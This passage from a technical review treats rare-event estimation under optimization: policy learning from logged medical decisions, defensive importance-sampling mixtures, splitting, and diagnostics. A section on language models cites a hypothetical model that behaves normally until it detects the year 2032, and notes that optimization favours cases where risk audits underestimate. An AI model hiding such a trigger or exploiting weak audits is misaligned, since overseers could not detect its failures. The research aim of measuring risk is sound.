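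In the table, 0 is the value of random treatment and 100 is the value of the best policy found with unrestricted use of the simulator. "Limited record" means the log omits some of the information that determines how the tumour develops. The figures are averages over five repetitions, with standard errors.

| Method | True value, limited record | Overestimate | True value, fuller record | Overestimate |
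|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized estimate with variance penalty | 77 ± 15 | 16 ± 14 | 63 ± 13 | 31 ± 13 |
| Restricted to actions the old policy takes often enough | 77 ± 14 | 16 ± 14 | 69 ± 10 | 25 ± 10 |
| Eligible actions | 96 ± 2 | −1 ± 2 | 90 ± 1 | 5 ± 2 |
| BCQ | 14 ± 0.2 | 81 ± 1 | 83 ± 15 | 15 ± 15 |
| PQL | 20 ± 6 | 74 ± 6 | 100 ± 0.4 | −3 ± 2 |

This comparison directly measures the gap between the estimated and true values of optimized policies, but the measurements are noisy. The first two methods' overestimates are barely larger than their standard errors with the limited record, and about two and a half times their standard errors with the fuller record. BCQ and PQL, which predict future rewards instead of maximizing a weighted estimate, had the largest gaps with the limited record, so optimization against importance weights is not the only possible cause of overestimation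 here.

The weights offer some support for the proposed mechanism. In the simulator, more than 95% of the logged patients had low rewards. With the limited record, these patients received 0.5% of the total weight under the method with a variance penalty and 5.4% under the eligible-actions method. The method with the lower share also had the larger overestimate. However, a low share does not prove overfitting, because a good policy should give little weight to bad outcomes that it could have prevented.

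### Why the usual safeguards fell short

A validation set comes from the same log as the training data. If a policy scores better in training by avoiding the treatments doctors usually give to the sickest patients, it will probably score better on the validation set too. The overestimates in the table are differences between validation estimates and true values, so the validation set did not remove them.

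The variance penalty applies to the policy as a whole, so avoiding a small group of contexts may hardly change the variance but can still raise the estimated value considerably. Shifting all rewards so that none is negative would make avoidance unattractive under the usual estimator, but it has no such effect under the self-normalized one.

Constraining a new policy to the behaviour policy (the field's term for the old policy) limits it to actions that the old policy takes with some minimum probability. But a finite log does not contain every such action in every context, so the new policy can still choose actions missing from the log. In medical records, these probabilities are also unknown, so analysts have to estimate them with a model, which may assign a non-negligible probability to a treatment that no similar patient received.

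The simulator tested this constraint only weakly, because the old policy took one of the two actions with probability 0.85 and the other with probability 0.15. Any threshold up to 0.15 therefore allowed both actions, and any higher threshold allowed only the nine-month schedule, which has a value of 68.

### The eligible-actions constraint

Liu and colleagues instead restrict the policy to actions that somebody actually took in a similar context. For a chosen distance ρ, the eligible actions in context x are

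A(x) = the actions that the log records in some context within distance ρ of x.

The policy must put all of its probability on eligible actions in every logged context. It can then no longer remove a whole group of similar patients from the estimate, because some of its actions must match theirs. Liu and colleagues proved that, for a single decision, the total weight of the entries within ρ of any logged context is at least

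1 − ρ · L · K,

where K is the number of actions and L limits how quickly the policy's probabilities can change from one context to another. As the log grows, the constraint relaxes until it allows every action that the old policy takes.

A test of the eligible-actions method used the records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The 25 possible treatments combined five dose levels for each of two drugs or fluids, and the reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days. On held-out patients, the estimated survival rate was 92.3% for the eligible-actions policy, 90.2% with the constraint to the behaviour policy and 86.9% with the variance penalty. The observed rate under the doctors' treatment was 81.1%.

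These estimates are also weighted, so they do not show that the learned policies would have saved more patients. A better sign is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision. It was 437 for the eligible-actions policy and just under 300 for the other two, out of 2,995 test patients.

Liu and colleagues considered only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the validation set. When they dropped this requirement, the policy they selected for PQL had an estimated survival rate of 96.3%, the highest of all, but an effective sample size of only 1.3 patients. The confidence interval ran from 57% to 100%, which in this case was wide enough to show that the estimate was unreliable.

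The results for different distances ρ show how much extra freedom alone can improve the estimate. As ρ rose from 0.4 to 1.0, the estimated survival rate on the training data rose from 91.6% to 99.1%. On the test data, it rose from 86.6% to 91.5% at ρ = 0.8, then fell to 90.2% at ρ = 1.0. The theoretical bound probably explains little of the good results, because with 25 treatments and ρ = 0.4 it guarantees a positive weight only if L is below 0.1, which a neural network could easily exceed.

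### Later work on logged decisions

Keeping a learned policy close to actions in the data is now a common strategy, according to *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026). Some methods restrict the policy itself, while others lower the predicted value of actions that the data do not support.

In *Policy learning "without" overlap*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) choose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its value, instead of the one with the highest estimated value. The bound holds for all candidate policies at once with high probability, so it has to leave a wide margin for any policy whose estimate is far too optimistic. A variance computed from the sample alone could not provide that margin for a policy whose actions are missing from the log, so Jin and colleagues also use the old policy's probabilities, which they assume the analyst knows. The learned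 policy is nearly as good as the best one if the log covers the best policy's actions well, even if it covers other policies' actions badly.

Work from 2026 has also refined the estimators. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, analysed an alternative that subtracts a baseline β from every loss before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

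β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ · (ℓᵢ − β).

With the best choice of β, this is at least as accurate as self-normalization in the long run. A policy that avoids every logged action gets an estimate of exactly β, so an analyst could discourage avoidance by setting β to the worst possible loss. But Jeunen and Gupta's proof covers only how accurate the estimate is for a given policy with bounded weights, and the most accurate β is generally not the worst loss.

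*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which a learner with data on 1,000 people picks the worse of two policies 36.5% of the time. The log seldom contains the worse policy's actions, so the estimate for that policy is noisy. This is closer to the ordinary optimizer's curse than to a missed region. To fix it, Liu, Qin and colleagues use a model's prediction of the outcome wherever the importance weight would be too large. An untried action then gets a predicted reward instead of zero, so the result depends on the prediction's accuracy.

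The thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) finds that the usual weighted estimator favours policies close to the logged actions, rather than policies that avoid them. Whether a search favours or avoids logged actions probably depends on how outcomes are coded, since an untried action counts as zero, which is the worst score for a positive reward but the best for a loss. The search method matters too. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) argues that, when there are many actions, how easily an algorithm can optimize an objective matters more than how accurately the objective estimates a policy's value.

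### How far the analogy goes

With logged decisions, as with rare-event estimates, a search can lower the estimated risk by shifting bad outcomes to regions without data. The experiments show that standard learning algorithms do this, and that a second sample from the same source may not reveal it.

But a log is missing some of the new policy's own actions, whereas rare-event estimation is missing some of the circumstances. An analyst with a log knows which actions the policy would take and can check how often the log contains them before looking at any outcome. In rare-event estimation, the weight p(x)/q(x) depends on the circumstances but not on the plan, so plans A and B have identical weights on the same draws.

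Self-normalization therefore doesn't help choose between such plans, because it divides all their estimates by the same total weight. Changing the coding to estimate safety instead of harm doesn't help either, because the estimated probability of safety is the average weight minus the estimated probability of harm, which puts the plans in the same order. The eligible-actions constraint has no exact counterpart, since a plan doesn't determine the weather, but designers can restrict plans to conditions they have tested.

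The difference is smaller when a plan affects which circumstances arise. A car whose software chooses mountain roads will encounter more long descents, and in the surgery example the first decision determines whether the later ones arise. If p depends on the plan, the weights do too, and an analyst can check them for signs of avoidance.

Losses were also common in these experiments. About 19% of the sepsis patients died, and the weak classifier got several labels wrong on a typical TMC item. The measured gaps are therefore weak evidence of the likely size of the error for harm with a probability of 10⁻⁵.

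### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the basic problem of estimating very small probabilities in language models. They estimated how often a small model would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one, given a distribution of input texts. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity.

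Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test problems, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values came from running models of one, two and four layers on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. This is barely enough for the rarest tokens, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times.

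For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no input that made the model produce the token, so they returned zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which avoids zeros but would not be possible in real use. Another method extrapolates by recombining parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent. It gave no zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

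Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity. The score is the target token's margin over its nearest rival in the model's output. On average, the method's estimates were closer to the true values than those from the extrapolation method, but some were severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu traced these to the distribution they had fitted to the model's activity, which matched its extreme values poorly.

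They suggest that a method that tends to overestimate risk may be preferable for safety audits. That is reasonable if nobody has tuned the model against the estimate. But optimization would favor cases where the method underestimates risk, and an average over 256 randomly chosen tokens does not show how large those underestimates can be.

Other methods estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses an altered, less safe version of the model as the proposal. For most questions, estimates from 1,000 draws from the altered model agreed with estimates from 10,000 draws from the original. This is good evidence that the method works for answers with probabilities of roughly 10⁻³ or more. But 10,000 draws from the original model would usually miss anything much rarer than 10⁻⁴, so the comparison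 could not reveal a rare kind of harmful answer that the altered model also fails to produce.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples unusual texts by repeatedly editing a completion and accepting or rejecting each edit. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples only from the original model but uses more of its runs on unfinished texts that look promising, an approach related to splitting. The second paper describes the field as at an early stage.

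In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a failure that sampling would hardly ever find. Hilton considers examining a model's internals more promising for such cases than only observing its behaviour.

None of these language-model studies optimized a model or plan against a rare-event estimate and then measured how far the estimate had drifted from the true probability. The closest is Wu and Hilton's untested proposal to train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a bad output. Their small models would suit such an experiment, because running a few billion random inputs after training would show whether the true probability had fallen along with the estimate.

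### Engineering design and automated driving

Reliability-based design optimization, in which engineers look for the best structure within a limit on failure probability, is a likely place to find direct evidence. The topology-optimization method that uses subset simulation already combines a search over designs with a rare-event estimate. To measure how the search affects the estimate's error, engineers would have to check the final design's estimate against plain simulation, then compare its error with the error for designs that the search did not select. At a failure probability of 10⁻³, about 100,000 plain simulation runs per design would give a relative error of 10%.

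The engineering results in the earlier sections cover parts of this comparison. Breitung's counterexamples involve no search over designs. In automated driving, Feng and colleagues measured how much a scenario library speeds up the evaluation of a given vehicle. They also warned about vehicles trained for a fixed test set, but did not measure that effect.

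## Mixture and defensive proposals

A simple protection against a badly chosen proposal is to draw part of the sample from p itself, which makes the proposal a defensive mixture. This bounds the estimator's variance and adds few runs. But the draws from p reach a rare failure region no faster than plain simulation would. To reach it sooner, the mixture needs a component that puts more draws there, which the designers have to choose without knowing how the next plan will fail.

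### A fixed share of nominal draws

A defensive mixture takes a share α of its draws from p and the rest from the designers' proposal q:

q_α(x) = α · p(x) + (1 − α) · q(x).

Hesterberg described the method in a 1988 thesis, and Owen and Zhou extended it in 2000. Each draw has the weight p(x)/q_α(x), whichever of the two distributions it came from. Since q_α(x) is at least α · p(x) everywhere,

p(x)/q_α(x) ≤ 1/α.

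With α = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10. Plan B from the earlier example causes harm above 5 or below −3.5. Under N(4,1) alone, every draw below −3.5 has a weight of more than 3 billion.

A limit on the weights also limits the variance. The second moment of one run is the integral of 1(harm) · w(x) · p(x), so it is at most μ/α. Write σ_p² = μ(1 − μ) for the variance of one run of plain simulation. Subtracting μ² from the second moment gives

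variance of one run ≤ μ/α − μ² = σ_p²/α + (1/α − 1) · μ².

He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, credit this bound to Hesterberg. The last term is negligible when harm is rare, so the mixture needs at most about 1/α times as many runs as plain simulation for the same precision. This makes sense because n draws from the mixture include about αn draws from p.

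The protection requires few extra runs when q is good. For plan A, which causes harm above 4, sampling from N(4,1) alone takes about 450 runs to reach a relative error of 10%. Taking a tenth of the draws from p instead raises this to about 510.

Yu, Lu and Li (2018), in *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction*, tested defensive mixtures on a five-dimensional integral. Ordinary importance sampling has infinite variance on this integral because the proposal falls to zero near the edges of the space, where the integrand stays above zero. They measured the mean squared error multiplied by the number of draws, which should stay constant if the variance is finite. For ordinary importance sampling, it rose from 0.14 with 10,000 draws to 8.6 with 160,000, because larger samples more often included a draw with a huge weight. For a defensive mixture with α = 0.1, it was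 between 0.03 and 0.05. With α = 0.5, it was steady at about 0.32, which is worse than ordinary importance sampling at the smallest sample size.

Yu, Lu, and Li's own method did far better on this test, with scores below 0.0003. It sets every weight above a threshold to zero, on the assumption that regions with large weights contribute little to the integral. That assumption held in their example but would be dangerous for plan B. If a draw from N(4,1) landed below −3.5, its weight would be far above any sensible threshold, and the method would delete the only evidence of the main failure.

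### Plan B with a defensive share

Suppose the designers assess plan B with α = 0.1 and 10,000 draws. The variance of one run drops from 26 billion times that of plain simulation to about ten times, but only about 1,000 draws come from p, and each lands below −3.5 with probability 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The expected number of hits is therefore 0.23, and about 79% of studies have none. In those studies the typical estimate is still 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a computed relative error of about 3.5%, so the plan passes the acceptance rule.

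The other 21% of studies usually contain a single hit. Its weight is about 10, so it adds 10/10,000 = 10⁻³ to the estimate, making it about four times too high. Almost the whole estimate comes from that one draw, so the computed relative error is close to 100% and the plan fails the rule. Without the defensive share, a hit would have given an estimated "probability" of at least 360,000. The mixture therefore makes overestimates much smaller and much more common, but a typical study is still wrong.

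Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. If an optimizer submits two plans like plan B and the designers assess each with new draws, there is a 96% chance that at least one passes. A plan that passed would also pass a second assessment 79% of the time.

If q never reaches a separate failure region of probability m, a study misses that region with probability about e^(−αnm). With 1,000 nominal draws, it finds any region with a probability above 0.3% at least 95% of the time. That would rule out the extreme plans that cause harm 16% of the time, but the optimizer can still use regions with probabilities between the limit, δ = 10⁻⁵, and 0.3%. Finding a region of probability 10⁻⁵ as reliably would take about 300,000 nominal draws, as many as plain simulation needs.

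### Wider components

The defensive part of the mixture can be a distribution wider than p, such as a normal with a standard deviation of 3, which puts many more draws in both tails. If a tenth of 10,000 draws come from N(0,3²), about 120 of them fall below −3.5. Their weights are at most 0.13, so no single draw dominates the estimate. The table compares several proposals for plan B, each with 10,000 draws.

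| Proposal | Expected hits below −3.5 | Studies with no hit | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(4,1) only | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Almost 100% | 10¹⁶ |
| 90% N(4,1), 10% p | 0.23 | 79% | 4.3 million |
| Plain simulation | 2.3 | 10% | 430,000 |
| 90% N(4,1), 10% N(0,3²) | 120 | Almost none | 30,000 |
| 90% N(4,1), 10% N(−3.5,1) | 500 | Almost none | 4,800 |

The wide component comes within a factor of about six of the component centred on the right place, and its designers don't need to know which side the failure is on. It works this well because x is a single number. Realistic circumstances have many dimensions, and a component that is wide in all of them wastes most of its draws.

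Suppose that each set of circumstances also includes a second, independent number that has no effect on harm. If the wide component has a standard deviation of 3 in that dimension too, the weight gains a factor p/g, where g is the density of N(0,3²). This factor averages 1 under g, but its average square is

∫ p(x)²/g(x) dx = 9/√17 ≈ 2.2.

Each irrelevant dimension therefore multiplies the second moment of the component's weights by about 2.2. Ten such dimensions multiply it by about 2,500, and the number of runs needed for a 10% relative error rises from 30,000 to about 75 million. With seven or more irrelevant dimensions, the wide component gives a larger variance than an equal share of draws from p.

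About 120 runs end in harm below −3.5 however many irrelevant dimensions there are, because harm still depends only on the first number, but most of these runs have almost no weight. With 20 irrelevant dimensions, the estimate in most studies falls back to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the rule approves plan B despite more than a hundred simulated failures on the side that q neglects. Designers should look at the unweighted failures as well as the estimate.

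A narrower component reduces this problem but also the benefit. With a standard deviation of 1.1, a hundred irrelevant dimensions multiply the second moment by only 4.6, but 1,000 draws give an average of 0.73 hits below −3.5, only about three times as many as 1,000 draws from p. Designers can also widen the component only in the dimensions they think matter, but this again depends on their guess about how the plan fails. Keeping a separate share for p helps in either case, because it limits every weight to one divided by that share.

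### One component for each dominating point

If the designers know where a plan fails, they can give each failure its own component. The standard recipe in large deviations theory is a mixture of exponential tilts, one to each dominating point:

q(x) = α₁q₁(x) + α₂q₂(x) + … + α_J q_J(x).

As with the defensive bound, the mixture's density is at least α_j q_j(x), so its weight at x is at most 1/α_j times the weight under q_j alone. Every failure has a small weight under the tilt to at least one dominating point, so it also has a small weight under the mixture. With a finite number of dominating points, any fixed positive shares make the mixture asymptotically efficient. For plan B, a mixture of N(5,1) and N(−3.5,1) in equal shares needs only about 890 runs for a relative error of 10%.

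The choice of weights also matters. In deterministic mixture weighting, the analyst takes a fixed number of draws from each component and weights every draw by p(x)/q(x), where q is the whole mixture. He and Owen note that fixing the number of draws from each component can reduce the variance and never increases it. A cruder method weights each draw by p(x)/q_j(x), where q_j is the component that produced it. This is also unbiased, but Cornuet, Marin and colleagues warn in *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2009) that one poor component can ruin the combined estimate, however good the others are.

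In Plan B's defensive mixture of N(4,1) and p, a nominal draw below −3.5 has a weight of 10 under the whole mixture but only 1 under p alone. The cruder method uses the weight under p alone, so each hit adds 10⁻⁴ to its estimate. Over any practical number of studies, its estimates average about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the true probability. The missing nine tenths would come from studies in which a draw from N(4,1) falls below −3.5, which happens in about one study in 3 billion.

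### Choosing the shares

Equal shares are safe when there are few components, but they waste draws when there are many and most are unhelpful. He and Owen proved that the variance is a convex function of the shares, so an optimizer can find the best shares without getting stuck in a local minimum. They take a pilot sample with equal shares, use it to estimate the variance for other shares, and draw the main sample with the shares that minimize this estimate.

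One test of optimized mixture shares used a three-dimensional problem with eight separate failure regions, each 16 times less likely than the one before. The total failure probability was 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. The mixture had 109 components: normal distributions of 12 different widths at each of nine centres, plus the original distribution p. Equal shares reduced the variance to 1/65 of that of plain simulation, and optimized shares reduced it by a further factor of about 25. With the optimized shares, about 85% of the draws came from components centred on the most likely region.

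The optimized shares depend on the failures in the pilot sample, so optimizing them can also cause the estimator to neglect a region. He and Owen protect against this by giving every component at least a tenth of an equal share. According to their theory, this minimum raises the lowest achievable variance by at most about 11%.

Even such a small share can be valuable if the component is in the right place. Suppose that one of 109 components were N(−3.5, 1) and had only the minimum share. About nine of 10,000 draws would come from it, and about half of those would land below −3.5, roughly 20 times as many as a 10% share of p would produce.

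The minimum is less helpful for p itself. In the rare-event test, p was not among the ten components with the largest shares, so its average share was at most 0.13%, or 130 of the 100,000 main draws. The optimization almost removed p, the defensive component, because it contributes little to precision once other components cover the known failures. He and Owen mention that a user may want a higher minimum for p. Someone worried about unknown failures should set one, since the pilot sample cannot show how much those failures matter.

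He and Owen also use a correction from Owen and Zhou's work that protects the precision of the best component. Every component's density integrates to one, so the average of (q_j(x) − p(x))/q(x) over draws from the mixture has an expected value of zero. The analyst can subtract multiples of these terms from the estimate without biasing it. With the best multiples, the variance is no larger than it would be if the analyst had used only the draws from the best component:

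variance of the estimate ≤ the smallest value of σ_j²/(nα_j),

where σ_j² is the variance of one run under q_j. In the rare-event test, the correction made almost no difference. It also cannot help in a study that has no draws from a failure region, since it uses only the known densities and the harm in the sample.

### When a missed region is minor

A mixture with a component for every dominating point may be impractical. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, considered the probability that random noise in the 784 pixels of an image makes a small neural network misclassify a handwritten digit. Their search took a week to find the first 100 dominating points, and there may have been many more.

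They argue that designers can often ignore the less important points. A study of practical length almost never contains a draw from a missed region, so its estimate is close to the seen harm, s, which is good enough if s is nearly all of μ. They proved that the relative error tends to zero as the event becomes rarer, with a moderate number of draws, under three conditions:

- s/μ tends to one.
- The proposal is efficient for estimating s.
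- The expected number of draws in the missed region tends to zero.

If s/μ instead settles at some constant c, the relative error is at most about 1 − c.

In Bai and colleagues' clearest example, the rare event is that the average of m random steps is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. Glasserman and Wang had proved that a proposal aimed only at the upper threshold has a second moment that grows without limit as m increases. But with 10,000 draws and m = 10, this proposal estimated the probability as 8.22 × 10⁻³, and an estimator that covers both sides gave 8.29 × 10⁻³. For m = 30, 50 and 100, the two estimates agreed to three digits. The lower side contributes about 0.8% of the probability at m = 10 and two millionths at m = 30.

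Their next example is a ten-step random walk that crosses a threshold, with ten dominating points. At the lowest noise level, a proposal aimed at the most likely point gave an estimate of 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.52 × 10⁻⁸. A mixture over all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸, with an interval twice as wide. Similarly, for the digit classifier, proposals using between 1 and 41 points gave nearly the same estimate, which agreed with plain simulation where that was feasible, and the interval tended to widen as they added points.

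These last two examples are weaker evidence for ignoring distant regions than they seem. Failures not beyond the first dominating point's plane contributed 15% to 26% of the probability in the random walk and about 20% in the classifier, so they were not negligible. The proposal aimed at the first point still sampled them, in 0.4% to 1.4% of its draws. Bai and colleagues recognize this and count only the more distant failures as missed when they check their conditions. The estimates were accurate because the others were close to the first point.

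Bai and colleagues also tested a case in which the missed region is as likely as the covered one. They changed the random walk so that crossing the threshold in either direction counted, but aimed the proposal at only one side. The estimate was about half the true value at every noise level, with a tight confidence interval. They consider this error acceptable when only the order of magnitude matters. They caution that their criterion should supplement the usual ones and that covering all the dominating points is safer where practical.

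Optimization can turn a minor region into the main one. Suppose the designers begin with a plan that causes harm above 4 or below −5. The lower region accounts for 0.9% of the harm, and sampling from N(4,1) gives a good estimate without it. If the optimizer moves to plan B, the lower region accounts for 99.9%. The third condition still holds, since the draws still miss the region, but s/μ is now about 0.001. This reply is inferred from how the acceptance rule works. Bai and colleagues estimate the probabilities of fixed events and do not consider a search over plans.

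Their argument can still hold under optimization if the designers find the most likely failure again for every plan. The search they used for the classifier does this in principle. It finds the most likely failure first, then excludes everything beyond that point's plane and looks for the next. For plan B it would begin with −3.5 and could safely ignore 5. But the search must be exact, which was possible for the classifier because the boundaries of its failure region are made of flat pieces that a solver can handle. For black-box software, the designers may have only a local search, and an optimizer will favour plans on which that search stops at a less likely failure.

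### Proposals learned from pilot runs

Without an exact search, designers can fit the proposal to failures from pilot runs and add a defensive component in case the fit is poor. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) works out how accurate this approach is. The analyst starts with N pilot draws from a target distribution, which for rare events could be a smoothed version of the perfect proposal. The analyst then puts a small bump of probability around each pilot draw, adds up the bumps to form a proposal, and takes n new draws from it.

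Without a defensive component, their bound on the average error has the form

n^(−1/2) + N^(−1/(d+4)),

up to constant factors, where d is the number of dimensions. The second term does not shrink as n grows, so extra draws cannot make up for a badly fitted proposal. A defensive component with sufficiently heavy tails changes the bound to

(1/√n) · (σ + a term of order N^(−1/(2d+8))),

where σ is the standard deviation of one draw when the analyst samples the target directly. The whole error now shrinks as n grows, and the poor fit only makes the estimate noisier.

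To achieve this, the defensive share should shrink in proportion to N^(−1/(d+4)). Halving the share then takes 32 times as many pilot draws in one dimension and about 16,000 times as many in ten. By these bounds, the defensive share should therefore stay large for any realistic pilot sample when there are many dimensions.

Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues also constructed an example showing why the version without a defensive component cannot have a better guarantee. The target has two equally likely peaks. With probability 2^(−N), all N pilot draws come from the left peak, and the fitted proposal then covers only that peak. They make the peaks narrower as n grows, so the n new draws still have a fair chance of missing the right peak. The average error therefore never falls below a fixed amount.

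With ten pilot draws, this happens only about once in a thousand studies, because the draws come from the target itself, where each peak has half the probability. In rare-event estimation, however, the designers have to find failures before they can fit anything to them. A pilot sample from N(4,1) would miss plan B's lower region, just as re-tuning from N(4,1) did. The bounds assume a pilot sample that represents the target, so they do not cover this kind of mistake.

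Their numerical test doesn't cover it either. The target was one-dimensional with a single peak, and the difficulty was in its tails. Estimates were unstable when the proposal had no defensive component. A moderate defensive share, or one that shrank according to the theory, made them stable.

The method of Cornuet and colleagues, which refits its proposal repeatedly, also depends on the starting sample. At each round, it recalculates the weights of all past draws under the mixture of every proposal used so far, then fits the next proposal to all the weighted draws. The mixture weights reduce the influence of a poor early proposal, but they add no draws in places that no proposal has reached. Cornuet and colleagues call such methods "what-you-get-is-what-you-see" and recommend using a significant part of the computation for the starting sample.

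Their own starting procedure draws from a broad distribution and adjusts its width to make the weights as even as possible. They calculate this evenness from the draws, so the weights can look even when the draws have missed a separate region. They call the procedure far from foolproof and prefer to use knowledge of the target when it is available.

### Extra copies and several scores in splitting

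A splitting study already contains a small defensive share, because its N original runs come from p. Designers can enlarge this share by exempting a fixed group of runs from selection and simulating each to the end. These runs find a neglected path as often as plain simulation does. In the earlier car example, where the score misses brake failures, which have a probability of 10⁻⁵, designers would need 100,000 exempt runs to expect one brake failure.

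Extra copying works much faster if the designers can recognize the neglected path. Each of the N runs starts with weight 1/N. When a run enters the path, the designers replace it with k copies that continue independently, each with 1/k of its weight. The expected total weight of the failures stays the same, so the estimate remains unbiased, but more runs follow the path.

In the car example, 1% of runs take a long descent, and one in a thousand of those ends in a brake failure. Suppose the designers start with 100 runs and make 1,000 copies of each run that reaches a descent. Each brake failure adds 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁵ to the estimate. About 47% of studies contain at least one brake failure, compared with 0.1% under the original score. A study takes about 1,100 runs on average. If the designers start with 1,000 runs instead, 99.8% of studies contain at least one failure.

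This is the splitting counterpart of a mixture component centred on a known failure. The designers need to know only that long descents are worth exploring, not that the brakes fail. But the copies help only after a run has entered the path. In the two-channel landscape, the extra copying has to begin during the climb, because an ensemble of 100 runs would rarely contain one that had reached the top of the upper barrier.

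A second score can guide that climb. Bréhier and colleagues' proof of unbiasedness covers practically any score, so designers can run separate studies with different scores and combine the results. But a simple average is not enough. In the two-channel experiment, a typical study with the horizontal score gave an estimate that was too low by a factor of almost four, so its average with an accurate estimate from the distance score would still be about a third too low.

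A better approach is to estimate each channel separately, using a score chosen in advance for that channel, and add the estimates. This requires a way to tell which channel each failure came through. Without one, the designers can take the larger of the two overall estimates. This is biased upwards, which is the safer direction for an acceptance rule, and it avoids the underestimate as long as one of the scores reaches the main channel.

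Another option is to combine the scores within one study, for example by ranking each run by the larger of two scores, one for its closeness to another vehicle and one for its brake temperature. The two scales then need to be comparable. If a moderately close vehicle outranks dangerously hot brakes, the algorithm still discards the runs on the descent. Ideally, runs with equal scores would have equal probabilities of failure, which again raises the problem of estimating the committor.

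Using several scores helps only if they miss different failures. Closeness to the vehicle ahead and speed of approach are separate measurements, but both stay low on an empty road. Studies based on these two scores would probably agree with each other, even though both would omit the brake failures there.

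## Checking the chosen plan and bounding its harm from above

Designers choose mixture components and scores before they know how the next plan will fail. Once the optimizer returns a plan, they can examine that plan itself. They can look for warning signs in the existing samples or gather new evidence that the optimizer has not seen. Some methods go further and count circumstances as harmful until a test shows otherwise.

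### Warning signs in the existing samples

A low effective sample size may be a warning sign, as in the sepsis study. For weights w₁, …, wₙ, this size is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². Analysts can compute it from all the draws or only from the harmful ones. They can also check the average weight, whose expected value is 1. The table shows typical values for plans A and B with 10,000 draws from N(4,1).

| | Plan A | Plan B |
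|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Effective sample size, all draws | 10 | 10 |
| Effective sample size, harmful draws | 1,800 | 820 |
| Estimated harm | Accurate | About 800 times too low |

The average weight is well below 1 because a typical study has no draw below about 0.2, where more than half of p's probability lies. This happens with any proposal far from p and is not evidence about harm. The effective sample size of all the draws is equally poor for both plans, although the estimate for plan A is accurate. The effective sample size of the harmful draws looks adequate for both plans because it depends only on failures in the sample.

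The average weight can also be close to 1 when the estimator has missed a region, because missing a region lowers the expected average only by that region's probability, which is 0.00023 for plan B's lower region. With a defensive mixture that takes a tenth of its draws from p, the average weight is usually within about 3% of 1, but 79% of studies still contain no draw from that region.

Choi and Glynn propose another diagnostic, the logarithmic relative accuracy. As in their theorem on small samples, n measures rarity and the number of runs is e^(rn). An accuracy of a means that the relative error shrinks roughly like e^(−an). For exponential tilts, their formula is

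a(r) = min over x in A of [I(x) + ½ · max(r − J(x), 0)] − min over x in A of I(x),

where A is the failure set, I is the rate function under the nominal distribution and J is the rate function under the proposal.

Suppose each run averages n standard normal steps, the event occurs if the average is above 1 or below −1.2, and the tilt shifts the mean to 1. By the formula, the accuracy rises as r/2 to 0.22 at r = 0.44, then stays there until r = 2.42, when the draws begin to reach the lower side. Plain simulation becomes more accurate than the tilted draws at r = 0.94. Choi and Glynn also proved that a mixture is as accurate on this scale as its best component, so adding draws from p would help in this example only beyond r = 0.94.

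The formula is useful for comparing proposals on a fixed budget when the failure set is known. But the minimum covers all of A, and a designer who knows only about the upper side would calculate an accuracy of r/2 for every r, the same as for an efficient estimator.

For splitting, analysts can count how many of the original runs still have descendants at the end. In one study by Bréhier and colleagues with 20 runs and the horizontal score, all the final runs came from only two ancestors. Even with the ideal score, only about N/(1 + ln(1/μ)) ancestors remain, where N is the number of runs and μ is the failure probability. That is about eight for N = 100 and μ = 10⁻⁵.

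A low count is a reason to use more runs, but it does not show that a path is missing. In the earlier car example, if the score ranks the other runs well, a study that misses the brake failures would end with about six ancestors, the same as if the brakes could not fail. The one study in a thousand that contains a brake failure would almost always end with a single ancestor, so the count would look worst in the only study that contains the main danger.

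None of these statistics can detect a failure region that contains no samples. The average weight comes closest, since a low value shows that the samples missed a large share of ordinary circumstances, but it doesn't show whether the plan causes harm there.

### Plain runs of the chosen plan

The simplest way to get new evidence is to draw plain runs from p after the optimizer has finished. This requires no guess about how the plan fails. If the probability of harm is μ, the chance that n runs all end safely is (1 − μ)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/μ. Plan B has μ = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, so about 13,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing harm at least once.

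This is enough to catch plan B, but not to approve a plan. After 13,000 harmless runs, designers can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of harm is below 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 23 times the limit of 10⁻⁵. To show that it is below the limit, they need about 300,000 harmless runs.

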